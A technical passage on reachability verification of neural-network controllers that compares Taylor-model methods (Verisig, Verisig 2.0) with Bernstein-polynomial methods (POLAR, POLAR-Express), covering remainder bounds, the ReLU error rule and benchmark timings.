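Layer-by-layer methods use the network's weights and the fact that each neuron applies a function of one variable to a weighted sum. They replace every activation function with a Taylor model and combine these models in Taylor-model arithmetic. They need no grid over the inputs, so they can handle controllers with many inputs, whereas sampling a whole network becomes impractical beyond a few. The oldest version uses ordinary Taylor expansions and therefore requires smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

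### The steps for one layer

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from a Taylor model of the network's inputs. They then repeat four operations for each layer:

1. Multiply the vector of Taylor models by the layer's weight matrix and add the biases. This gives one Taylor model per neuron, for the input to its activation function.
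2. Compute an interval [a, b] that contains this input.
3. Expand the activation function around the midpoint c of the interval, up to the chosen order, and bound the error over [a, b].
4. Insert the Taylor model from the first operation into the expansion and add the error bound to the remainder.

After the last layer, the result is a Taylor model of the command in terms of the initial state x₀, which is what the closed-loop algorithm needs.

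The second operation resembles boxing the controller's input, but it loses much less information. The interval only determines where to expand the activation function and how large the error can be. The full Taylor model is then substituted into the expansion, so the polynomial part still expresses how each neuron depends on x₀.

The result is sound because, for any fixed x₀, the neuron's actual input lies both in its Taylor model evaluated at x₀ and in [a, b]. The expansion and its error bound therefore hold for that input, so the new Taylor model contains the neuron's output. Repeating the argument for each layer covers the whole network.

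### Derivatives and the Lagrange remainder

Expanding a function to order k around c leaves an error that Taylor's theorem gives in the Lagrange form:

f(x) − p(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ) · (x − c)ᵏ⁺¹ / (k + 1)!

for some point ξ between c and x. The theorem does not identify ξ, so the analysis bounds the derivative over the whole interval. If its absolute value is at most M, and the interval extends a distance w on each side of c, the error is at most M·wᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!.

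For sigmoid and tanh, every derivative is a polynomial in the function itself. Let y be the sigmoid of x. Its first derivative is y(1 − y), so by the chain rule one can differentiate any polynomial P(y) by computing P′(y)·y(1 − y), which is another polynomial in y. For t = tanh x, the same rule holds with 1 − t² in place of y(1 − y). *Multi-variable Integration with a Neural Network* (2022) lists the sigmoid's first ten derivatives and the first eight of tanh, which begin as follows:

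| Derivative | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| First | y(1 − y) | 1 − t² |
| Second | y(1 − y)(1 − 2y) | −2t(1 − t²) |
| Third | y(1 − y)(1 − 6y + 6y²) | −2(1 − t²)(1 − 3t²) |
| Fourth | y(1 − y)(1 − 2y)(1 − 12y + 12y²) | 8t(1 − t²)(2 − 3t²) |

Bounding a derivative over [a, b] thus reduces to bounding a polynomial in one variable. The sigmoid's third derivative equals s(1 − 6s), where s = y(1 − y) lies between 0 and 1/4, so the derivative always lies between −1/8 and 1/24. The third derivative of tanh lies between −2 and 2/3.

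There is also a general formula for the sigmoid, which *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023) states as

σ⁽ᵖ⁾ = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ · A(p, k−1) · yᵏ(1 − y)ᵖ⁺¹⁻ᵏ, with k running from 1 to p.

The coefficients A(p, k−1) are the Eulerian numbers. They do not depend on x, so a tool can store them in a table and compute high-order derivatives quickly. Ivanov and colleagues find the exact extreme values of derivatives up to the fourth order and use conservative numerical bounds for higher orders.

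### The sigmoid expanded at zero

At x = 0 the sigmoid has the value 1/2, first derivative 1/4 and second derivative 0. Its second-order expansion is therefore the straight line 0.5 + 0.25x. The third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value, so the error is at most

(1/8)·|x|³/6 = |x|³/48.

If the neuron's input stays in [−0.5, 0.5], this bound is 0.0026, so the line is a close approximation. On [−4, 4] the bound is 1.33, which is more than the sigmoid's whole range of 1. The line's largest actual error on that interval is 0.52, at x = 4, where the line reaches 1.5 and the sigmoid is 0.98.

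Raising the order works well on the small interval. Adding the next term, −x³/48, reduces the error to at most |x|⁵/480, or 0.000065 on [−0.5, 0.5]. On [−4, 4], however, the same term raises the bound from 1.33 to 2.13 and the true error from 0.52 to 0.82. Xie and Alanwar computed the true error on [−4, 4] for higher orders and found that it was 2.1 at order 8, about 700 at order 32 and 1.6 million at order 64.

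The coefficients of the sigmoid's Taylor series at zero shrink more slowly than the powers of 4 grow. At x = 4, the terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. The series diverges there because the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has singularities in the complex plane at x = ±iπ, where its denominator is zero. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance from its centre to the nearest singularity, even for real x. For the sigmoid at zero this distance is π, or about 3.14, and for tanh it is half as much.

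The series for a neuron centred at c has a larger radius of convergence, √(c² + π²), because the sigmoid flattens out away from zero. This does not always improve the Lagrange bound. If the interval still contains zero, the bound depends on the large derivatives there, and it grows with the order once the interval extends more than π on each side of c. Taylor expansion is therefore least suitable for neurons whose inputs range widely on both sides of zero.

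A tool can always fall back on the neuron's exact output range. The sigmoid is increasing, so on [−4, 4] its output lies in 0.5 ± 0.482. This is much tighter than a straight line with a remainder of ±1.33, but it is only a range enclosure. Polynomials other than Taylor expansions can avoid such a large remainder. For example, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 has an error of 0.00044 on this interval.

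This matters more in practice when the neurons' inputs range widely. Xie and Alanwar ran the same analysis with Taylor and with Chebyshev polynomials on random layers of 16 tanh neurons. When the inputs ranged over ±0.5, the proven output sets were almost equally wide. At ±2, the Taylor sets were typically 3 times as wide as the Chebyshev sets, and at ±6 they were 46 times as wide. The difference was much smaller in closed loops. On Tora, the cart on a spring, the widest initial set they could verify with degree-4 polynomials was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with Chebyshev as with Taylor. For a cruise controller the factor was only 1.05. Xie and Alanwar attribute the small factors to a limit in how they represent sets, which affects both kinds of polynomial equally.

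### How remainders grow between layers

Even when every expansion is accurate, the remainder can grow quickly, because each layer also has to carry forward the errors of the layers before it. Let a neuron's input have the Taylor model p + [−r, r], where p stays within w of the midpoint c. After a second-order expansion of the sigmoid, the radius of the output's remainder is at most

σ′(c)·r + |σ″(c)|·(w·r + r²/2) + e,

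where e is the Lagrange bound. Truncating high-degree terms can add more.

Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the inherited part is the larger one. A sensor reading v has a Taylor model with remainder ±0.01 and a total range of [−0.03, 0.884]. The neuron computes the sigmoid of 0.2v + 0.1, so its input lies in [0.094, 0.277], with midpoint 0.185. The third derivative is at most 0.124 in absolute value on this interval, which gives a Lagrange bound of about 0.000016. The inherited error of ±0.01 becomes 0.2 × 0.248 × 0.01, or about ±0.0005, roughly 30 times as much. (The remainder interval in the original example leaves out zero, although the error at the midpoint is zero. A correct interval must include errors of both signs.)

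A single sigmoid shrinks errors because its slope is at most 1/4, but the weighted sums can enlarge them by more than this. Suppose every neuron has 20 inputs with weights of ±0.5 and works near its steepest point. An error of up to r in each input can grow to 10r in the weighted sum and 2.5r in the output. Three such layers multiply the remainder by about 16. With tanh, whose slope reaches 1, they multiply it by 1,000. Many of the real errors would cancel, since they come from the same earlier neurons and enter with different signs, but interval arithmetic misses this because it treats them as unrelated.

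Shen and Chou consider this a basic weakness of the scheme. They argue that linear Taylor models are often too loose, because the scheme approximates each layer without regard to later ones, while higher-order models take too much computation for large networks. They instead compute linear bounds backwards through the network.

### From Verisig to Verisig 2.0

The first version of Verisig, from 2019, computed each neuron's output by solving a differential equation instead of expanding the activation function. The function g(t) = σ(tx) starts at 0.5, satisfies ġ = x·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(x) at t = 1, so Flow* could integrate this equation as if the neuron were part of the plant. The integration took many steps for every layer, which made the tool slow.

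In 2020 experiments by Ivanov and colleagues, Verisig ran about ten times faster with Taylor expansions than with its earlier method. For the cruise controller, the time for one slice of the initial set fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes. Ivanov and colleagues also compared both versions with a mixed-integer program that enclosed each sigmoid between piecewise-linear functions with about 100 pieces. The mixed-integer program was about as fast as the Taylor method on small networks, but on the cruise controller it took over an hour for most initial sets, and some runs had not finished after 24 hours. The Taylor method's running time grew linearly with the number of layers and hardly depended on the size of the initial set.

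In 2021, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, added two techniques from the analysis of differential equations to slow the growth of the remainder. The first is preconditioning, which they apply in every layer. After the weighted sums, the vector of Taylor models has the form

z = c + Mx + N(x) + I,

where x stands for the initial state rescaled to [−1, 1], Mx is the linear part, N(x) contains the higher-order terms and I is the remainder. The tool factors M into QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and R is upper triangular. It then introduces new coordinates y = Rx + Qᵀ(N(x) + I), so that z = c + Qy. The activation functions are expanded in terms of y, and only afterwards does the tool substitute the expression for y.

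Rotating the coordinates helps because step 4 bounds polynomials by intervals, and the rotation aligns the set more closely with the axes. The linear terms usually dominate when the variables lie in [−1, 1], so they are a reasonable guide for choosing the rotation. The tool multiplies everything out again before the next layer. It could keep the layers' models separate, but most of the variation would then stay in the innermost model, and preconditioning would do little after the first layer.

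The second technique, shrink wrapping, acts on the Taylor model of the plant's state. Verisig 2.0 uses a simple version that computes the range of each state variable, gives each variable a new symbol that covers this range, and sets the remainder to zero. This encloses the state in a box, which discards any relation between the state variables. Ivanov and colleagues found the usual, more elaborate version no more precise in early experiments. Because frequent shrink wrapping would lose too much information, the tool applies it only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent of the model's total range.

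Verisig 2.0 can also use many processor cores. The neurons in a layer depend only on the previous layer, so each core can expand a different neuron.

### Results for Verisig 2.0

Ivanov and colleagues tested 17 controllers on ten plants, including the six that ReachNN's developers had used. The others include an underpowered car that must build momentum to climb a hill, and a racing car that steers around a corner using 21 laser distance readings. The baseline was the Taylor-model version of Verisig. The table gives times in seconds for some of the controllers. A dash means the tool did not prove the property, and "n/a" marks plants that ReachNN* cannot handle because they switch between equations.

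| Plant | Hidden layers | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 40 | 49 | – | 69 |
| Benchmark 5 | 3 × 100 sigmoid | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Benchmark 5 | 3 × 100 tanh | 48 | 168 | – | – |
| Tora | 3 × 20 sigmoid | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 tanh | 529 | 1,512 | – | – |
| Hill-climbing car | 2 × 16 sigmoid | 48 | 52 | 33 | n/a |
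| Hill-climbing car | 2 × 200 sigmoid | 1,241 | 4,311 | – | n/a |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 tanh | 636 | 697 | 703 | n/a |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 tanh | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | n/a |

Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of the 17 properties, and the older Verisig proved 11. ReachNN* proved 9 of the 13 it could attempt, and the range-based tool NNV proved none of those 13. The tanh controller of benchmark 2 was the only one that no tool could verify.

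The five additional proofs are the clearest evidence that preconditioning and shrink wrapping help, since the older tool also propagates Taylor models. The largest speedup over that tool is a factor of 21 on benchmark 5, but this partly reflects the 40 cores, and the factor is 5 on a single core. For the racing car, the speedup is 14 even on one core, while for the quadrotor there is almost no difference. Parallel computation helps most with wide layers, as in the car with 200 neurons per layer, and least where computing the plant's reachable sets takes most of the time.

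ReachNN* proved both Tora properties in Ivanov and colleagues' runs, although it had not in its developers' own. The developers' runs were much shorter, so Ivanov and colleagues may have used finer settings.

The initial sets were small, and the one for the cruise controller covered only a twentieth of the lead car's possible starting positions. If the other slices take as long, covering the whole range would take about three hours on 40 cores. On the hill-climbing car, the remainder also grew faster with larger networks. Huang and colleagues argue that inserting one Taylor model into another often still causes overestimation, even with preconditioning and shrink wrapping, and they designed POLAR partly to reduce this overestimation.

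### Expanding the network as a single function

One can avoid composing approximations between layers by expanding the whole network at once. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, do this for smooth networks with one output f. Let x_c be the centre of the input region and δ the distance vector from it. Their bound is

f(x_c + δ) ≤ f(x_c) + ∇f·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + (L/6)·‖δ‖³.

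Here ∇f is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at x_c. Standard automatic differentiation software computes both directly from the network. Only L, a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, needs a proven bound. It limits how quickly the network's curvature can change.

To get L, the method works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the outputs of the previous layer, taken together, have Lipschitz constant A, and their matrix of first derivatives has Lipschitz constant B. For each single output i, let B_i and C_i be Lipschitz constants of its gradient and Hessian. A neuron with incoming weights w then has a Hessian with Lipschitz constant

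C = S₃‖w‖³A³ + 2S₂‖w‖²AB + Σᵢ |wᵢ|·(S₂‖w‖AB_i + S₁C_i),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ bound the first three derivatives of the activation function. They are 1/4, 0.096 and 1/8 for sigmoid, and 1, 0.77 and 2 for tanh. In the first layer, A is 1 and the other constants are zero, so a sigmoid neuron has C = ‖w‖³/8. For a single neuron with weight 1, the error bound is therefore |δ|³/48, exactly the Lagrange bound from before. In deeper networks C can be much too large, like ReachNN's layer-by-layer Lipschitz constant.

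Because of this, the second-order bound is not always the best. Entesari and Fazlyab also compute two simpler bounds and keep the smallest of the three. On a ball of radius ε around x_c they are:

- order 0: f(x_c) + L₀ε, where L₀ is a Lipschitz constant of the network
- order 1: f(x_c) + ‖∇f‖ε + ½L₁ε², where L₁ is a Lipschitz constant of its gradient
- order 2: f(x_c) + ‖∇f‖ε + ½λε² + (L/6)ε³, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if that is negative.

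For a single sigmoid with x_c = 2 and ε = 1, the three bounds are 1.131, 1.034 and 1.007, and the true maximum is 0.953. The order-2 bound is tighter than the order-1 bound whenever ε is at most 3(L₁ − λ)/L, which is 2.3 in this example. Most of its remaining slack comes from replacing the negative curvature at x = 2 with zero. Keeping the curvature would give 0.967, but with several inputs this requires solving a harder optimisation problem. Entesari and Fazlyab found that such refinements improved the bounds only modestly for the extra computation.

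When the bound is too loose, the method uses branch and bound, splitting the input region and bounding each part separately until the gap to the true maximum is below a set tolerance.

### The quadrotor test

Entesari and Fazlyab applied the method to a quadrotor with six state variables and linear discrete-time dynamics. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons imitates a model predictive controller that steers the quadrotor to the origin past two spherical obstacles. The analysis covers ten control steps, or one second. Entesari and Fazlyab compared the method with an earlier one that uses the gradient but not the Hessian. The table gives averages over ten runs.

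| Tolerance | Method | Regions examined | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First-order | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | Second-order | 120,000 | 109 |
| 0.001 | First-order | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | Second-order | 435,000 | 531 |

At the coarser tolerance, the second-order method examined about an eighth as many regions and was almost three times faster. At the finer tolerance, it examined about a quarter as many, and the difference in time was smaller than the variation between runs. Each region takes longer because the method must compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue.

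The saving in regions was smaller at the finer tolerance, although the cubic error term should help more as the regions get smaller. This is probably because the method bounds the linear and quadratic terms separately, as if both could reach their maximum at the same point. The resulting slack shrinks only with the square of the region's size, as the first-order error does.

The reachable sets in this test are rotated boxes. The method finds each face by maximising a weighted sum of the next state's coordinates over the current box. This sum includes both the current state and the command, so the method accounts for how they cancel within a control step. Between steps it keeps only the box, so it loses the dependence on the initial state. The expansion could preserve that dependence, because the cubic error term bounds the network from below as well as from above. The quadratic polynomial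 and this error bound therefore form a Taylor model that the closed-loop algorithm could use, but Entesari and Fazlyab did not test this.

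## Bernstein polynomials for single neurons, including ReLU

Taylor expansions cannot handle the kink in a ReLU, and they are inaccurate for sigmoid and tanh neurons whose inputs range widely. Bernstein polynomials avoid both problems. ReachNN used them to approximate the whole network, but Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the polynomial then grows quickly with the number of inputs. Their next tool, POLAR, approximates one neuron at a time. Each activation function has a single input, so a one-dimensional grid is enough.

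### One neuron at a time

POLAR processes each layer in the same four steps as Verisig's Taylor method, except that it approximates the activation function differently in the third step. Let [a, b] be an interval that contains the neuron's input. Huang and colleagues approximate the activation function σ on [a, b] with its one-variable Bernstein polynomial p of degree k, rescaled from [0, 1] to [a, b]. Computing p requires only k + 1 values of σ.

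Sampling each neuron separately reduces computation most for plants with many state variables. The controller of the 12-variable quadrotor, for example, has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each. A grid over the network's inputs with ten cells per axis would have a trillion cells, whereas taking 1,000 samples per neuron requires 192,000 sigmoid evaluations per control step.

The disadvantage is that POLAR bounds each neuron's error separately, so errors that cancel in the real network add up in the analysis. For example, the network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) computes x. On [−1, 1], the degree-2 polynomials for its two neurons are (x + 1)²/4 and (1 − x)²/4. Their difference is exactly x, because the two approximation errors are equal at every x and cancel. But each neuron's remainder is at least ±0.125, and interval arithmetic adds the two to get x + [−0.25, 0.25]. A Bernstein polynomial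 for the whole network would equal x exactly.

### The sampled remainder

For a general activation function, POLAR bounds the error by sampling, as ReachNN does, but on a line. It divides [a, b] into m equal cells with centres c₁, …, c_m and uses the remainder [−ε, ε], where

ε = largest |p(cᵢ) − σ(cᵢ)| + L·(b − a)/m

and L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on [a, b]. As in ReachNN, the second term allows for larger errors between the samples.

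Wang and colleagues, who developed the successor tool POLAR-Express, justify this bound as a special case of ReachNN's bound for several variables. The flaw in ReachNN's proof does not arise with one variable, so POLAR's bound is sound.

On [−4, 4], the degree-3 polynomial for the sigmoid is about 0.5 + 0.145y − 0.0015y³, and its largest error is 0.107. With 100 cells, each 0.08 wide, the allowance for points between samples is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, so ε is at most 0.127. With 1,000 cells, the allowance falls to 0.002. Huang and colleagues' first formula for POLAR omits the Lipschitz constant L, which is the same as setting L to 1. This is valid for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but makes the sigmoid's allowance four times as large as necessary.

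Huang and colleagues described Bernstein polynomials as more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same order. For the sigmoid, whether this is true depends on the width of the interval. The table gives the largest true error of each cubic polynomial.

| Neuron's input | Taylor, centred at 0 | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.00006 | 0.00075 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.82 | 0.107 |

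The Taylor polynomial is about 12 times as accurate on the narrow interval, but the Bernstein polynomial is almost 8 times as accurate on the widest. Neurons in the same network can have narrow or wide input intervals, depending on their weights and the current set of states, so using the same kind of polynomial for all of them would be a poor choice.

### An exact bound for ReLU

Sampling overestimates the approximation error for ReLU neurons. If a neuron's input y lies in [1, 2], ReLU(y) = y and the Bernstein polynomial reproduces it exactly, but the sampling formula with 100 cells still gives a remainder of ±0.01. If the next layer adds 20 such outputs with weights of ±0.5, these unnecessary remainders add up to ±0.1.

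Wang and colleagues replace sampling with a rule that has three cases:

- If a ≥ 0, the neuron's output is y, with no remainder.
- If b ≤ 0, the output is 0, with no remainder.
- If a < 0 < b, the output is p(y) − p(0)/2, with remainder [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

The third case follows from two facts about the gap p(y) − ReLU(y). First, the gap is never negative. The value p(y) is a weighted average of ReLU's values at the grid points, and the grid points themselves average to y under the same weights. Because ReLU is convex (its graph never bends downwards), the average of its values is at least its value at the average, so p(y) ≥ ReLU(y).

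Second, the gap is largest at y = 0, where it equals p(0). The slope of p is a weighted average of ReLU's slopes between neighbouring grid points. Those slopes all lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of p does too. To the left of zero, the gap is p(y), which never decreases because the slope of p is at least 0. To the right of zero, the gap is p(y) − y, which never increases because the slope of p is at most 1.

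The error is zero at both ends of the interval, so it takes every value from 0 to p(0). Lowering p by p(0)/2 centres this range on zero, and no smaller remainder is possible for a polynomial of this shape. For (y + 1)²/4 on [−1, 1], sampling with 200 cells gave an error interval of [−0.2575, 0.2575]. The exact rule gives [−0.125, 0.125] and requires only p(0).

BERN-NN's lower bound relies on the same fact. The proof by Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues shows that p increases up to zero but gives no adequate argument for the positive side. Wang and colleagues cover both sides, using the convexity of p and its slopes at the ends of the interval.

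The proof also works for other convex functions made of two straight pieces. Wang and colleagues point out that the polynomial lies entirely on one side of any convex or concave function, so the error interval can be half as wide as the symmetric one. For example, a sigmoid is concave wherever its input is positive. But the point where the sigmoid and its polynomial differ most is not known in advance, so a tool would have to find or bound the largest gap. The special algorithm in POLAR-Express covers only ReLU.

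### The slow gain from higher degrees

On [−1, 1], the degree-1 polynomial is the line (y + 1)/2, which equals 1/2 at zero. Under the rule, this becomes 0.5y + 0.25 with remainder ±0.25. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues note that the degree-1 polynomial is the usual linear upper bound on ReLU in network verification, so higher degrees extend a standard method.

At degree 2, the grid points are −1, 0 and 1. Only the last has a non-zero ReLU value, and its weight at y = 0 is 1/4, so p(0) = 1/4. At degree 3, the grid points are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, with weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and

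p(0) = (3/8)·(1/3) + (1/8)·1 = 1/4.

At degree 4, the two positive grid points are 1/2 and 1, with weights 4/16 and 1/16, and

p(0) = (4/16)·(1/2) + (1/16)·1 = 3/16.

| Degree | Gap p(0) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.25 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.25 | ±0.125 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1875 | ±0.094 |
| 10 | 0.123 | ±0.062 |
| 100 | 0.040 | ±0.020 |

Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that increasing the degree k of a convex function's Bernstein polynomial never raises the polynomial's value at any point, so a higher degree cannot widen the band. But the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k.

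The gain also depends on where the kink lies. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues computed the area of the band on [−6, 10], which is p(0) times the width of the interval. It is 60 at degree 1, 37.5 at degree 2, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8. Degree 3 improves on degree 2 here because the interval is not symmetric around zero. If the kink is close to one end, a higher degree hardly helps. On [−0.1, 1.9], p(0) is 0.095 at degree 1, 0.090 at degree 2 and 0.081 at degree 4.

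High degrees are also difficult to use inside a network, because the degrees multiply from layer to layer. With 12 state variables, raising the order from 4 to 10 increases the maximum number of terms per neuron from 1,820 to 646,646. If the Taylor models have a lower order than p, the arithmetic moves the extra terms into the remainder, which can cancel the benefit. The degree-4 polynomial on [−1, 1] is

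p(y) = 3/16 + y/2 + 3y²/8 − y⁴/16.

On [-1, 1], the degree-4 Bernstein polynomial of ReLU is (3 + 8y + 6y² − y⁴)/16, and its error band is 3/16 wide. Order-2 Taylor model arithmetic with y as the variable moves the y⁴ term into the remainder, which adds 1/16 to the width, for a total of 1/4. The degree-2 polynomial gives the same width with less computation.

Taylor expansions are easier to truncate than Bernstein polynomials, because dropping the highest-order terms of a Taylor expansion leaves the Taylor expansion of lower order. The coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial change with its degree, so a truncated one is not the Bernstein polynomial of lower degree. Huang and colleagues blamed this for a failure in POLAR's first experiments, which used Bernstein polynomials for every neuron. POLAR could not prove the property for the sigmoid controller of benchmark 2, although ReachNN* and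 Verisig 2.0 did.

### When the more accurate polynomial gives a larger remainder

One might expect a tool to compute both a Taylor and a Bernstein model of each activation function and keep the one with the smaller error. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample. A sigmoid neuron has an input with the Taylor model

0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], where y ranges over [−1, 1].

The first candidate is the Taylor expansion 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−0.000079, 0.000192]. The second is the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3], 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder [−0.000242, 0.000242]. The Taylor remainder is just over half as wide as the Bernstein remainder.

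Wang and colleagues insert the input's Taylor model into each candidate and report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the Taylor form and [−0.0253, 0.0253] for the Bernstein form. The Bernstein form therefore gives the tighter result, although it is the less accurate candidate.

The reason is that the input already has a remainder of ±0.1, and the polynomial has to carry it forward. Interval arithmetic does this one term at a time, so the result depends on the size of the coefficients as well as on the approximation error. Carrying out the calculation in standard order-3 arithmetic shows the separate contributions:

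| Source of the output's remainder | Taylor form | Bernstein form |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term | ±0.0250 | ±0.0249 |
| Cubic term | [−0.0004, 0.0005] | ±0.0001 |
| Approximation error | [−0.0001, 0.0002] | ±0.0002 |
| Total | [−0.0255, 0.0257] | ±0.0252 |

The Bernstein form's smaller coefficients more than make up for its larger approximation error, but the two totals differ by only about 2 percent in this calculation, far less than in the published figures. The Bernstein total nearly matches its published value, while the Taylor total is only about half of its published value. The example therefore supports the claim that the ranking can change, but not the size of the published difference.

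A ReLU example shows the reversal more clearly. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.6x + [−0.4, 0.4] for x in [−1, 1], so that it lies in [−1, 1]. The degree-1 model, 0.5y + 0.25 ± 0.25, halves the inherited error to ±0.2, for a total of ±0.45. The degree-2 model, y²/4 + y/2 + 1/8 ± 0.125, has half the approximation error. Its linear term also contributes ±0.2, but its quadratic term adds ±0.16, for a total of ±0.485. If the input is instead 0.9x ± 0.1, the degree-2 model has the smaller total error, ±0.2225 against ±0.3. For inputs of this form that fill [−1, 1], the two totals are equal when the inherited error is about ±0.29.

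Coefficient size can matter much more on wide intervals than in the published example. On [−4, 4], interval arithmetic multiplies a small input error by up to 1.25 with the Taylor cubic and by about 0.22 with the Bernstein cubic. Here the Bernstein polynomial has a smaller approximation error and also passes on less of the inherited error.

### Choosing after composition

POLAR therefore postpones the choice until it has inserted the neuron's input into both polynomials. For a smooth activation function, the steps are:

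1. Build a Taylor polynomial and a Bernstein polynomial over [a, b], each with a valid remainder. (The Taylor remainder can come from the Lagrange formula.)
2. Insert the Taylor model of the neuron's input into each.
3. Keep the result with the narrower remainder.

Both results contain the neuron's output for every initial state, so the choice cannot make the analysis unsound. Computing both requires a second polynomial and a second composition for each neuron. The rule accounts for only one neuron at a time, so it does not guarantee the narrowest remainder at the network's output, which also depends on how later layers combine the neurons.

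Xie and Alanwar choose among several error bounds for the same polynomial. Each bound has an independent proof, and they keep the smallest. This is safe to do before composition because the polynomial stays the same. One bound is a Lagrange bound for polynomials that match the function at Chebyshev nodes, which lie closer together near the ends of the interval. At degree N, it is 2^N times smaller than the Lagrange bound for a Taylor expansion, if both use the same bound on the derivative. For a quadratic approximation of the sigmoid on [−4, 4], this reduces the bound from 1.33 to 0.33.

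Albool and Shoukry avoid sampling for Bernstein activations by computing the offsets of their two parallel lines from the activation's coefficients. For example, the line through the endpoints of the activation (y + 1)²/4 on [−1, 1] has slope 1/2. Subtracting y/2 from the activation leaves a polynomial with Bernstein coefficients 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so its values lie in [0, 0.5]. Computing the coefficients on each half of the interval gives [0.25, 0.5], which is the exact range. Sigmoid and tanh are not polynomials, so this method cannot replace sampling for them.

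### POLAR-Express: the ReLU rule and multithreading

POLAR-Express combines the exact ReLU rule with parallel computation. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the rule on benchmark 5, whose ReLU controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. With the same settings, POLAR took 7.1 seconds, while POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds and produced tighter flowpipes. The full results list 1.8 seconds as the single-threaded time, so parallel computation does not explain the speedup.

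The rule saves time because it replaces a set of samples with a single value of p, and because neurons that are inactive over the whole input set can be left out of the calculation. In benchmark 1, propagation through a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons took 0.09 seconds in total with ReLU, 1.0 second with sigmoid and 2.6 seconds with tanh. The three controllers are different, so the activation function may not account for the whole difference, but sigmoid and tanh still require sampling.

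Like Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express can process the neurons of a layer in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared its running time with one thread and with 12 on a six-core processor. The table gives the time in seconds for the network and the plant separately.

| System | Hidden layers | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant, 1 thread | Plant, 12 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 × 20 ReLU | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
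| Benchmark 5 | 3 × 100 ReLU | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 tanh | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 64 tanh | 25.5 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 809 | 317 | 198 | 213 |

For the two ReLU networks, managing the threads takes longer than the parallel work saves. Benchmark 5 has the widest layers in the table, so the number of neurons alone does not determine whether threads help. The quadrotor benefits most because each neuron carries a polynomial in 12 variables, which requires much more arithmetic. Its network analysis became 2.6 times faster, but the whole run became only 1.9 times faster because the plant analysis does not use the extra threads.

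## Keeping remainders symbolic between layers

A better polynomial for each neuron reduces the error that a layer adds, but does little about the error carried over from earlier layers. The remainder contains this earlier error and, as Wang and colleagues point out, still suffers from the wrapping effect. POLAR and POLAR-Express reduce this effect by keeping remainders symbolic. They store the remainder from an earlier layer together with the matrices that act on it, and turn it into a box only at the end of the network.

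### Multiplying the matrices first

In the earlier example of the wrapping effect, rotating a square by 45 degrees twice and enclosing the result in a new box each time doubles the half-width from 1 to 2. Multiplying the two rotation matrices first gives a single 90-degree rotation, which maps the square onto itself, so the half-width stays at 1.

The same trick works for any chain of linear maps A₁, …, A_m. Applying the product A_m⋯A₁ to the original box once gives the smallest box around the true image.

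A network's weight matrices also contain both positive and negative entries, which lets many errors cancel when the matrices are multiplied together. In the earlier example of three layers of 20 tanh neurons with weights of ±0.5, interval arithmetic multiplies an inherited error by 1,000. If the signs of the weights are random, a typical entry in the product of the three matrices has an absolute value of 2, and the absolute values of the 20 entries in a row add up to about 40. Multiplying the matrices before bounding the error therefore makes the inherited error about 25 times smaller.

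### Splitting the activation polynomial

Activation functions are nonlinear, so the matrices of successive layers cannot simply be multiplied. Huang and colleagues solve this by splitting each activation polynomial into its linear term and everything else.

Let the network's input have the Taylor model p(x₀) + I₁, where x₀ is the initial state. The first layer has weights W₁ and biases B₁. Let Q₁ be the diagonal matrix that contains the linear coefficient of each neuron's activation polynomial. Let R₁ stand for the other terms of those polynomials (the constants and the powers from the square upwards), and E₁ for the intervals that bound their approximation errors. The layer's output is then

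Q₁W₁p + Q₁B₁ + R₁(W₁(p + I₁) + B₁) + E₁ + Q₁W₁I₁.

POLAR evaluates everything except the last term in ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic, which gives a polynomial q₁ and an interval J₁. For the last term, it stores the matrix Q₁W₁ and the box I₁ separately. The output is therefore

q₁ + J₁ + (Q₁W₁)I₁.

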